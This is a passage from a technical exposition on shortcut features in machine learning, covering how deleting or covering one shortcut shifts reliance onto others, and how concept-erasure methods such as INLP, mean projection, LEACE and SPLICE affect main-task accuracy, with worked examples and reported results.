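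To measure how much the full model relied on the extra input, Khani and Liang changed its value at test time and counted a prediction as correct only if it was right for every possible value. The full model's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 47.3% on the paired digits and from 83.5% to 66.7% on the celebrity photos. The core model's accuracy could not change because it did not have this input. It is therefore robust to a false annotation, but not necessarily to a change in the earrings themselves.

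The group results are consistent with the theory. Deletion could have harmed a conflicting group, depending on the unseen directions in which its members varied, but none of these groups lost accuracy. However, weak core features would produce the same pattern. With only 1,000 training pairs, a network recognizes the left digit imperfectly, even though that digit determines the label.

As the training set of digit pairs grew, the difference in accuracy between the two models shrank, which is better evidence for the theory. In the linear model, the difference disappears once the training examples span every direction, because both models then predict perfectly.

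The full model can rely on the shortcut even when a model without it is equally accurate. If the examples in the three-feature case spanned all three directions, the formula would give w = 2/(1 + 9) = 0.2. The full model would make no errors on ordinary data, but its predictions would still change if someone altered s alone.

### Toxic comments

The third dataset consists of about 11,000 Wikipedia comments, each with at least one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay", "black", "Chinese" or "young". Human raters labelled each comment as toxic or not. Khani and Liang deleted the terms by replacing each with the same placeholder. They trained a logistic regression on word frequencies, using 500 labelled comments.

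Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but it changed much more on comments containing particular terms. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 on non-toxic ones. The full model had evidently treated the word as a sign of toxicity. Without the word, the model flagged fewer harmless comments that mention gay people but missed more abusive ones.

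Both changes affect the same small demographic group, gay users, who would have fewer of their ordinary comments blocked but see more abuse get through. Whether they gain overall depends on how common each kind of comment is and how much harm each kind of error does, which the accuracy figures do not measure.

Deletion also made the model's accuracy more even across identity terms. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points among non-toxic ones. The effect was small for "straight" and "young" and large for "male" and "Chinese", and it did not depend simply on how often a term appeared in toxic comments.

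These results support the theory less strongly than the digit results do, because the identity terms were not always redundant. Khani and Liang found that some comments were toxic in reference to one group but not another, so replacing the term removed real evidence. They also found biased labels. For example, raters had marked as toxic a comment stating that a user "is gay". A model that uses the word scores higher by reproducing this bias, so some of the measured loss in accuracy may be an improvement.

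### Recovering the lost accuracy with unlabelled data

Robust self-training can recover some of the lost accuracy if unlabelled examples are plentiful. Engineers train the full model on the labelled data and use it to label the unlabelled examples. They then train a second model, without the shortcut, on both the true and the generated labels.

In the linear setting, Khani and Liang prove that this second model makes the same predictions as the full model if there are more unlabelled examples than features. Its weights on z are Πθ + w(I − Π)β, the same as the full model's when the shortcut is written out in terms of z. It effectively reconstructs the shortcut from the core features. Changing s alone no longer affects its predictions, but it makes the same errors as the full model. In the three-feature example, the group that varies in the third feature would again have a squared error of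 16.

With 50,000 unlabelled examples, the results for images were:

| Group | Full model | Core model | Self-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paired digits, all** | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Same digit | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Different digits | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| **Celebrities, all** | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Both | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
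| Only lipstick | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Only earrings | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |

On the digits, self-training restored average accuracy, but the conflicting pairs lost most of their gains, roughly as the theory predicts. On the celebrity photos, it recovered most of the lost average accuracy and the conflicting groups kept nearly all their gains, a better outcome that the linear theory does not explain. On the toxic comments, accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.6%. Khani and Liang suggest that unlabelled data cannot recover the part of the loss that comes from deleting real evidence or from biased labels.

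### Reliance on a second shortcut

Most real data contain several shortcuts, and deleting one can increase a model's reliance on another. With shortcuts s₁, s₂ and so on, each with its own vector βᵢ, the minimum-norm solution gives the first a weight of

w₁ = (θ·Πβ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼ β₁·Πβⱼ) / (1 + β₁·Πβ₁),

where the sum runs over the other shortcuts. If two shortcuts overlap positively along the seen directions and both have positive weights, each reduces the weight on the other. Deleting one raises the weight on the one that remains.

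For example, let θ = [2, 2, 2], β₁ = [1, −3, 0] and β₂ = [1, 0, −3], with [1, 0, 0] again as the only training example. When the model has both shortcuts, it gives each a weight of 2/3. Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1.

| Shortcuts available | Equivalent weights on z | Squared error, second feature only | Squared error, third feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | [2, −2, −2] | 16 | 16 |
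| Only s₁ | [2, −3, 0] | 25 | 4 |
| Neither | [2, 0, 0] | 4 | 4 |

Deleting both shortcuts helps both groups, but stopping after the first leaves one of them worse off than before.

Khani and Liang found a mild version of this effect in the celebrity photographs. They compared a network that had hair colour and earrings as extra inputs with one that had only earrings. Without hair colour, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with earrings and no lipstick, and from 81.8% to 79.6% for people with only lipstick. Changing the earring input lowered accuracy by 15.4 points in the network with hair colour and by 16.8 points in the one without it.

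Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found much larger shifts with a modern image network and UrbanCars, a dataset built for the purpose. Each picture shows a car, and the task is to tell city models such as sedans from country models such as pickup trucks. The background and a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures, and both fail to match it in only 0.25%.

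Some of the methods Li and colleagues tested need annotations of the shortcut. One of these, domain-independent training, uses a separate classifier for each value of the shortcut. The table compares it with ordinary training and with their own method, the last-layer ensemble. The accuracies for each group are calculated from the averages and gaps they report.

| Training method | Average, training proportions | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
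|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Domain-independent, background annotated | 94.7% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Domain-independent, object annotated | 94.2% | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
| Domain-independent, both annotated | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Last-layer ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Correcting for the background lowered accuracy by 19 points on pictures with a misleading object, and correcting for the object lowered it by 24 points on pictures with a misleading background. Either correction raised accuracy on pictures where both cues were misleading. None of these methods deletes the shortcut from the input, so the experiment does not test Khani and Liang's proof directly, but it shows the same shift in reliance from one feature to another.

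The order in which a network learns shortcuts can determine which one a correction strengthens. After one pass through UrbanCars, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures. By the second pass, it relied less on the background and more on the object. Li and colleagues trained a second network with extra weight on the pictures the first one got wrong. When they used errors from the first pass, misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy by 8.1 points instead of 15.3, but misleading objects lowered it by 13.3 instead of 11.2. When they used errors from the second pass, misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy by 23.3 points and misleading objects by 5.3.

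Adding a second network to detect shortcuts did not solve the problem. The appendix to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) extends Learning from Failure, which trains one network to pick up the shortcut and another to avoid it. With two shortcut networks instead of one, the final model was slightly more sensitive to both cues than an ordinary network.

The last-layer ensemble did much better and lost less than one point of average accuracy, so the large trade-offs in the table are not inevitable. It trains separate output layers on pictures with swapped backgrounds, pictures with swapped objects and unedited pictures, then combines their outputs according to the kind of change it detects. To use it, engineers have to know what the shortcuts are and be able to edit them.

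The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, many training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When Li and colleagues added a watermark to test pictures, a standard network's accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 30 points. Training the network's last layer on pictures with changed backgrounds increased that rise to 36 points, which suggests that the network relied more on the watermark. However, the validation set has only fifty pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference is just three pictures.

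### When covering one shortcut harms a group

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives an exact condition for this effect in a simple model of classification, where the features are independent given the label. Each feature contributes its odds in favour of a label, as in the worked example with one core feature and one shortcut. Engineers *cover* a shortcut by randomising it in the training data, so the model gives it no weight.

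Suppose the core feature favours its label by 3 to 1, a first shortcut by 9 to 1 and a second by 5 to 1. When only the first shortcut misleads, the core feature and the second shortcut together favour the correct label by 15 to 1, which outweighs the 9 to 1 against it, so the model is right. If engineers cover only the second shortcut, the core feature's 3 to 1 is outweighed by the first shortcut's 9 to 1, and the model gets all these examples wrong. If they also cover the first, only the core feature remains and the model gets them right again.

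The second shortcut had happened to offset the first. Alavi proves that covering a shortcut turns a group's predictions from right to wrong exactly when the shortcut pointed to the correct label for that group and the remaining evidence is too weak to support it. Worst-group accuracy over all combinations of shortcuts never falls, because covering a shortcut can only help the group that every shortcut misleads.

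Experiments with bird photographs were consistent with this. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of training pictures, and a watermark matched it in 90%.

| Shortcuts covered | Only watermark misleads | Only background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

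Accuracy fell more when the core feature was weak. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four artificial shortcuts, each right 95% of the time. Covering a shortcut that pointed to the correct label for a group, while another still pointed to the wrong one, lowered that group's accuracy by 33 points on average. Covering all four raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%, close to the limit of about 73% that the network could reach from the animals alone. The original network had scored 99.2% on pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set.

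Larger models do not reliably avoid the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reports that, for models that learn from pictures and text together, the benefit of scale became negligible when several misleading attributes were present (correlation 0.05, not statistically significant).

Language models show similar side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) applied four methods of reducing stereotypes to ten models. Reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often increased another, such as religious bias, or made the model worse at telling sensible continuations from irrelevant ones.

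In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and often favour long ones. When they trained a small language model with a penalty on length, its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

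Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of shift. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward, then measuring several features of its answers, such as length, confidence and flattery. A test on a fixed set of prewritten answers can show that the reward no longer favours length, but not what the model will do instead.

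## Projecting a feature out step by step: negation words in sentence-pair classification

Engineers can delete a word or a number from a model's input, but many properties of a text have no fixed place in it. An author's gender, for example, may show in dozens of small word choices. Engineers often remove such properties by erasure, which edits the network's representation instead of the text. Researchers call the property they want to remove the *concept* and the model's intended prediction the *main task*. A popular erasure method works in many small steps, and when the concept and the main-task label are correlated, it can remove the core features too, until the model does no better than chance.

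### Iterative null-space projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, or INLP. It relies on a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict the concept from the representation *h*. A linear probe computes the score w · h and predicts one value of the concept if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The algorithm has three steps:

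1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Flatten every representation along the probe's direction w, as in other kinds of erasure.
3. Train a new probe on the results, and repeat until no probe does better than always naming the most common value of the concept.

The directions at right angles to w make up the probe's *null space*, where its score is always zero. Step 2 moves each representation to the nearest point in that space.

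A single projection is often not enough, because other directions may also carry information about the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. The last layer of a classifier is usually linear, so it cannot use information that remains in non-linear form. To use INLP in a classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues apply the projections just before the last layer and then retrain that layer.

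They tested this on tweets in African American English and Standard American English. The main task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, and the concept was the author's race, with dialect as a stand-in. The two sentiments were equally common overall, as were the two dialects. The ratio in the table is the share of African American English among the positive tweets, and of Standard American English among the negative ones. The gap is the difference between the dialects in how often the classifier recognises a given sentiment.

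| | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.6 | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy after | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gap before | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gap after | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because dialect helps predict sentiment when the ratio is above 0.5. But the classifier reached 0.76 at a ratio of 0.5, where dialect doesn't help. If the other evidence is equally good at a ratio of 0.8, losing the shortcut should lower accuracy from 0.84 to about 0.76. Accuracy fell to 0.67, so roughly half of the 17-point loss looks like damage to the core features.

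### Why the probe uses main-task features

A probe uses any information that helps predict the concept. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for grassland that relies on a cow's horns, because cows usually stand on grass. Projecting out this probe's direction would remove information about the horns, which the main task needs.

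One might hope to avoid this when the concept's own features are good enough. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe may use main-task features even then. They make four assumptions:

- The representation splits neatly into main-task features z_m and concept features z_p, and does not change while the probe trains.
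- A linear probe can predict the concept perfectly from z_p alone.
- Training produces the *maximum-margin* probe, the one whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only z_p, the main-task features also separate the two values of the concept.

The first two assumptions make a clean probe easier to get. The third is realistic for long training, since a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss on separable data gradually approaches the maximum-margin solution. The last describes the correlation between the concept and the main task, and concerns only a few examples. Kumar and colleagues also centre the representations on zero, so the probe needs no constant term.

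Their Lemma 3.1 states that the probe then gives some weight to z_m. To prove it, they start with the best clean probe, which has weights w on z_p, scaled so that the nearest examples score exactly 1 on the correct side. They shift a little of its weight to the main-task features:

score = α (w · z_p) + |w| √(1 − α²) (e · z_m).

Here e is a direction of length one that separates the nearest examples, and α is slightly less than 1. The total length of the weights stays the same, so a higher score means a greater distance from the boundary. For a nearest example with concept label y = ±1, the score on the correct side becomes

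α + |w| √(1 − α²) b, where b = y (e · z_m) > 0.

Lowering α from 1 to 0.98 reduces the first term by 0.02. If |w|b is 0.5, the second term adds about 0.10. The gain exceeds the loss whenever α is close enough to 1, because the square root grows much faster than 1 − α. A small enough shift also does not bring any of the examples farther from the boundary too close to it. The mixed probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, so training selects it even though both are 100% accurate.

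The same proof applies with the main task and the concept swapped. Under matching assumptions, a maximum-margin classifier for the main task uses the concept even if the core features suffice. Training can therefore favour a redundant shortcut here too, as Khani and Liang found for minimum-norm models.

### A worked example with two features

The example below is hypothetical, and the arithmetic is the author's own. Each representation has one main-task feature *m* and one concept feature *c*. The main-task label is the sign of *m*, and the concept is the sign of *c*. The table lists only the examples with a positive label. Each has a mirror image with a negative label and both signs reversed, and each share includes both.

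| Example | Share | *m* before | *m* after one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.6, *c* = 0.8 (aligned) | 30% | 0.6 | 0 |
| *m* = 1, *c* = 2 (aligned) | 50% | 1 | −0.32 |
| *m* = 1, *c* = −2 (conflicting) | 20% | 1 | 1.6 |

A clean probe would use only *c*, and its nearest examples would be 0.8 from the boundary. The maximum-margin probe points in the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead, which raises this distance to 1. Projecting out that direction changes the main coordinate to

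m′ = m − 0.6 (0.6m + 0.8c) = 0.64m − 0.48c.

Suppose the main-task classifier was clean, meaning it used only the sign of *m*, and engineers leave it unchanged. Before the projection, it was right on every example. Now it is wrong on half of them, has no basis for classifying another 30%, and is right only on the conflicting 20%. The errors therefore fall on the aligned examples, the opposite of what happens when a model relies on a shortcut. The classifier now also depends on the concept, with a weight of −0.48.

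Retraining the last layer would not solve this, because only one coordinate is left, 0.8m − 0.6c. It equals −0.4 for the aligned example with *m* = 1 and *c* = 2, and 2 for the conflicting one. Their mirror images are at 0.4 and −2. Reversing the classifier's sign would correct the aligned examples but misclassify the conflicting ones.

The projection has not removed the concept either. The remaining coordinate has the opposite sign to *c* in every example where it is not zero, so a new probe can still predict the concept from it. INLP would continue with a second projection, which would remove this last coordinate. The classifier would then give every example the same label and misclassify all those with the other label, whether or not the concept had pointed to the right one.

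### What the theorem adds

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 generalises this. If the probe uses both kinds of features, the first projection mixes them:

z_m′ = z_m − (ŵ_m · z_m + ŵ_p · z_p) ŵ_m.

Here ŵ_m and ŵ_p are the main-task and concept parts of the probe's weights, with the full weight vector scaled to length one. After the projection, the main-task features depend on the concept, and the concept features depend on the main task. Later projections cannot undo this mixing, because a projection has no inverse. If the probe uses only main-task features, which is less likely, the first projection damages those features and leaves the concept untouched.

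The theorem also implies that enough projections would reduce a representation to zero. Each projection shortens the representation, as long as the new direction isn't a combination of earlier ones and the representation extends along it. On real data, Kumar and colleagues found that the representations shrank but did not reach zero. They suggest that features unrelated to the concept survive because they don't help a probe predict it.

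### Measuring correlation and reliance

To test the argument, Kumar and colleagues varied the *predictive correlation* κ (kappa) between the two labels. With labels coded as +1 and −1, κ is the share of examples on which they match:

κ = P(y_m · y_p > 0).

κ is the share of aligned examples. It is 0.5 when the labels are unrelated in balanced data, 1 when they always match, and 0.8 in the worked example.

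They also propose a *spuriousness score* for how much a classifier *f* relies on the concept. It compares the classifier's accuracy on conflicting examples with that of a clean classifier:

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(conflicting) / Acc_clean(conflicting)|.

If a clean classifier gets 80% of the conflicting examples right and *f* gets 60%, the score is 0.25. Training a classifier on examples that all have the same value of the concept gives an estimate of the clean accuracy, because it cannot learn to rely on the concept.

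The score doesn't always show whether a classifier uses the concept. In the worked example, the classifier has begun to use the concept after the first projection, but its score stays at zero because it still gets all the conflicting examples right. A classifier that has lost all its information and guesses at random gets a positive score even though it doesn't use the concept.

For artificial text, Kumar and colleagues could measure the classifier's reliance on a concept directly by changing the concept in the input and recording how much the predicted probability moved. In experiments with noisy labels, this measure correlated with the spuriousness score at 0.83 to 0.95.

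### Tests on clean classifiers

Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that would gain nothing from using the concept. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. The main dataset, MultiNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first. Contradictions often contain words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", so a model can use negation as a shortcut. But "The hall was packed" and "The hall was empty" contradict each other without any of these words.

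| Dataset | Main task | Concept | Training examples for the clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain number words? | Length of the sentence | Sentences of one length |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words in the second sentence | Pairs without negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
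| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from words and location | Tweets attributed to white authors |

For the three real datasets, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that turns a text into a vector, together with a linear last layer. They then froze both and ran INLP on data with different values of κ. Each real dataset had 10,000 examples, and the synthetic one had 1,000.

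Training on a single value of the concept does not guarantee that a classifier ignores it. Khani and Liang's example with a constant shortcut shows that a model can give weight to a feature that never varies in training. But Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that the classifiers for real text did ignore the concept. When κ was 0.5, the first probe for the concept scored about 50%, so it did not detect the concept in the representation. At higher values, the probe's accuracy rose in proportion to κ, evidently because the probe was using main-task features, which the projections then removed.

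On the synthetic text, accuracy on the main task eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, at every value of κ, and it fell sooner when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, accuracy reached 50% at every value of κ except 0.5. On the two sets of tweets, accuracy ended below 60% when the labels were correlated. Replacing RoBERTa with BERT, a similar but older model, gave the same pattern.

The collapse at κ = 0.5 on synthetic text cannot come from a correlation across the whole dataset. It may come from chance patterns among the few examples nearest the boundary, which are all that Lemma 3.1 requires, or from the number of directions removed.

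At κ = 0.8 on the synthetic text, accuracy held up until iteration 27. Removal starts at about iteration 21, so this was the sixth or seventh projection. The delay is probably because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary an example lies. If an example's score started at 1 and each projection lowered it by 0.15, the label would stay correct for six projections and change at the seventh. Many examples with similar scores would change at about the same time, so accuracy would drop suddenly even though the scores had fallen steadily.

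Other measurements support this explanation. The representations of real text shrank as the projections continued. On synthetic text, the probe's spuriousness score, which measures its reliance on main-task features, approached its maximum of 1 in the early rounds. The encoder was frozen throughout, so the late collapses that Prakash and Martin found in continued training cannot explain the result.

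### Stopping at the first drop

Stopping the removal when accuracy on the main task begins to fall can leave a classifier that relies on the concept more than the original did. On the synthetic text with κ = 0.8, this rule would have stopped the removal at iteration 27. At that point, changing the sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began. This is expected if the first projections mix the two kinds of features.

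These runs kept the last layer fixed, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP for use with retraining. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the synthetic text, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE, retraining the last layer after every projection. Accuracy fell less but still dropped by more than 20% on all three datasets when κ was above 0.8. On the synthetic text with κ = 0.8, the first drop came at iteration 29, and changing the length then moved the predicted probability by about 10 points.

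The retrained runs are the fairer test of INLP as a way to build a classifier. They show the same problem to a lesser degree, and the complete drop to guessing seems to depend partly on keeping the last layer fixed.

### One projection or many

The collapse also depends on how many directions engineers remove and how they choose them. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) replaced the trained probe with the difference between the mean representation of examples with the concept and the mean of those without it. Projecting this single direction out of the word vectors left a linear classifier unable to separate male-associated from female-associated words. INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to do the same.

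Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain that the direction of a maximum-margin probe depends only on the outermost examples of each group. Projecting along it can therefore leave most of the two groups easy to tell apart. The mean depends on every example, although a few extreme ones can distort it.

In the worked example, the difference between the means has direction (0.28, 0.96), which is much closer to the pure concept direction than the probe's direction of (0.6, 0.8). After projecting out this direction, the main coordinates of the three examples in the table are 0.34, 0.38 and 1.46. All are still positive, so the unchanged classifier still classifies every example correctly. Both concept groups now have the same mean, so a linear probe trained with the logistic loss would learn nothing, and there would be no second projection.

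Correlation can still affect the mean, however. If only 2% of the examples conflicted and 68% had *m* = 1 and *c* = 2, the main coordinate of that 68% would be −0.02 after the projection. The errors would again fall on aligned examples.

Extra projections can have side effects that look like benefits. The correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after INLP, but stayed at 0.373 after the single mean projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues then added random projections and got the same increase, so the improvement had nothing to do with gender.

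Accuracy declined gradually in other experiments. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) used non-linear probes and moved each representation to the nearest part of the probe's boundary, which they approximated as locally flat. On tweets labelled for sentiment and dialect, repeating this process slowly lowered accuracy on the main task, while the gap between dialects shrank quickly at first and then levelled off.

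| Method | Accuracy | Gap between dialects |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 73.9% | 30.2 points |
| INLP | 69.6% | 17.6 points |
| Non-linear probes | 72.9% | 9.2 points |

This does not contradict Kumar and colleagues' results, because the two studies used different methods and models. Iskander and colleagues used a non-linear probe, which gives different examples different directions, so no step flattens the whole space along one line. They also took their representations from a model trained to predict emojis in millions of tweets, whereas Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for a single yes-or-no question. Fine-tuning may concentrate the evidence for that question in a few directions, which a short series of projections can remove. Neither study tested this explanation.

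Erasing a concept therefore makes accuracy fall suddenly to chance only in some cases, most likely when the concept and the label are strongly correlated, the last layer stays fixed and the projections continue for many rounds.

### Why a drop does not prove that the model used the concept

Researchers also use erasure to study what a model relies on. In *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, researchers remove a concept from a model's representations and then test the model on its main task. If performance drops, they conclude that the model had been using the concept.

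Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers are counterexamples. The classifier for contradictions was trained on sentences without negation words, and its representation showed no sign of negation, yet applying INLP to remove negation lowered its accuracy to 50%. Amnesic probing would wrongly imply that the classifier had relied on negation.

A common check is to remove the same number of random directions and see whether that lowers accuracy less. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran this check in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, where LEACE is an erasure method that computes its projection from a formula instead of by training probes. They removed three grammatical properties from BERT's representations and measured how often it predicted the right word. Without any removal, it did so 94% of the time.

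| Directions removed | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, concept | 9% | 15% | 73% |
| Same number, random | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Mean projection, concept | 79% | 65% | 87% |
| Same number, random | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| LEACE, concept | 87% | 71% | 90% |
| Same number, random | 94% | 94% | 94% |

INLP failed the check for two of the three properties because removing random directions did even more harm. The number of directions explains much of this. INLP used 779 projections for grammatical relations and 765 for detailed parts of speech, while the representations in the standard version of BERT have only 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing of the representation. Mean projection used 41 and 45 projections, respectively. In the original study by Elazar and colleagues, INLP passed the check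 for all three properties, but with fewer projections.

When mean projection removed the broad parts of speech, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" and by 80 points on conjunctions, but by only 5 points on nouns and not at all on verbs. Some of these groups seem to be tiny, because all the figures for conjunctions are multiples of 20%, as they would be with five examples.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that mean projection and LEACE can establish a causal link between the concept and the model's behaviour. Passing the check shows that the harm is not just from losing dimensions, but it does not answer Kumar and colleagues' objection. When the concept is correlated with the main task, its direction overlaps with the main-task features, while a random direction usually does not. Removing the concept's direction can then do more harm than removing a random one, even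 if the model never used the concept.

A second check adds the concept's true label back to the edited representation. Accuracy recovered to about 97% for all three properties with mean projection and LEACE, but to between 87% and 97% with INLP, so INLP had destroyed more information that the labels could not replace. However, 97% is above the original 94%, which suggests that the labels supply information the original model lacked. A label correlated with the main task can improve predictions whether or not the model used the concept before.

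A more direct check is to run the same removal on a classifier known not to use the shortcut, with the same correlation in the data. If its accuracy falls as much as the studied model's, the drop is not evidence that the studied model relies on the shortcut. Kumar and colleagues recommend this test for any removal method. They also suggest avoiding probes where possible, for instance by training on pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. This requires pairs that cover all the ways the concept can appear.

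### Keeping the main task out of the probe

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in their original work. In each round, they trained the probe only on examples with the same main-task label, so the label could not help it predict the concept. In the worked example, a maximum-margin probe with a constant term, trained only on the positive examples, would point in the direction (−0.14, 0.99). Projecting out that direction would leave the classifier correct on every example. But in the experiment on tweets, they used this precaution and accuracy still fell by 17 points at a ratio of 0.8. Features can be correlated even among examples with the same label, and many rounds of projection can remove useful information even if each probe picks up little besides the concept.

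Holstege and colleagues instead train two linear probes together, one for the concept and one for the main task, and require their directions to be at right angles. They repeat this to find several directions of each kind, use statistical tests to decide when to stop, and project out only the concept's directions. On MultiNLI and two photograph datasets, their method separated the concept from the main task better than earlier methods did. It works best when the two features are nearly at right angles in the representation, as they are in the worked example, where the only difficulty is finding them.

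Preserving information about the main task can leave some of the concept in the model's representations. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), earlier methods that kept more task information no longer guaranteed that no linear classifier could recover the concept.

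## Erasing gender from biographies at the least cost to predicting occupation

A single projection, computed from a formula, can stop every linear classifier from learning a person's gender from the representation of their biography, without the many rounds of iterative null-space projection. But when gender and occupation are correlated, any projection that does this makes predictions of occupation somewhat less accurate.

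### Linear guardedness

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) first defines the goal of linear erasure. A representation *linearly guards* a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from it with a lower average loss than a classifier that gives every example the same output. This must hold for every convex loss, including logistic loss and squared error.

They prove that a representation *h* linearly guards a concept *c* exactly when the mean of *h* is the same for every value of the concept. For a concept with two values, this is equivalent to

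Cov(h, c) = 0,

where Cov(h, c) is a vector containing the covariance of each coordinate of *h* with *c*. It points along the difference between the two group means.

Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score in a group is its score at the group's mean. With a convex loss, the average loss in a group is at least the loss at that average score. If both groups have the same mean, the classifier therefore does no better than one that gives everybody the same score. If the means differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the logistic loss.

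The guarantee concerns loss, so a linear rule can still predict gender with high accuracy. Suppose *h* is a single number that is 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the rest, with the signs reversed for men. Both means are zero, so a linear classifier can't use *h* to lower the logistic loss, yet guessing "woman" whenever *h* is positive is right 90% of the time.

### One kernel, several ranges

A linear erasure method multiplies each representation by a matrix P, after centring the data on zero. Write g = Cov(h, c) for the concept and t = Cov(h, y) for the main-task label *y*. The covariance of Ph with the concept is Pg, so P guarantees linear guardedness exactly when

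Pg = 0.

This constrains the *kernel* of P, the set of vectors that P sends to zero, but does not determine its *range*, the set of vectors that P can produce.

The mean projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues uses the range at right angles to g. LEACE instead picks the range that moves the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance between *h* and Ph. It rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated, projects at right angles there, and reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values, the result is

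h′ = h − g (g · Σ⁻¹h) / (g · Σ⁻¹g),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of *h*. Both methods move each representation along g. Mean projection bases the distance only on the position along g, while LEACE uses the best linear estimate of the concept from all the coordinates.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters add a second constraint:

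Pt = t.

SPLICE erases gender from the representation while keeping the representation's covariance with the main-task label exactly as it was. It makes the smallest change that satisfies both constraints. The method is called SPLINCE in the version of the paper published at NeurIPS 2025.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the choice of range with a two-coordinate example. The first coordinate, x₁, and the concept *c* are independent, and each is +1 or −1. The second coordinate is x₂ = x₁ + c, and g points along it. The main-task label and the SPLICE row below are additions to their example. When x₁ and *c* agree, the label equals their shared value, and when they differ, it matches x₁ half the time and *c* the other half.

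| Method | New representation | Average squared change | Covariance with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₁ + c) | 0 | (0.5, 1) |
| Mean projection | (x₁, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 0) |
| LEACE | (x₁, x₁) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| SPLICE | (x₁, 2x₁) | 2 | (0.5, 1) |

All three methods map the second direction to zero and leave x₁ as the only information, but they differ in which output coordinates contain it. A frozen classifier that uses only the second coordinate would do no better than guessing after mean projection, but would still be right 75% of the time after LEACE or SPLICE, the same as before erasure.

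### Retraining cancels the difference

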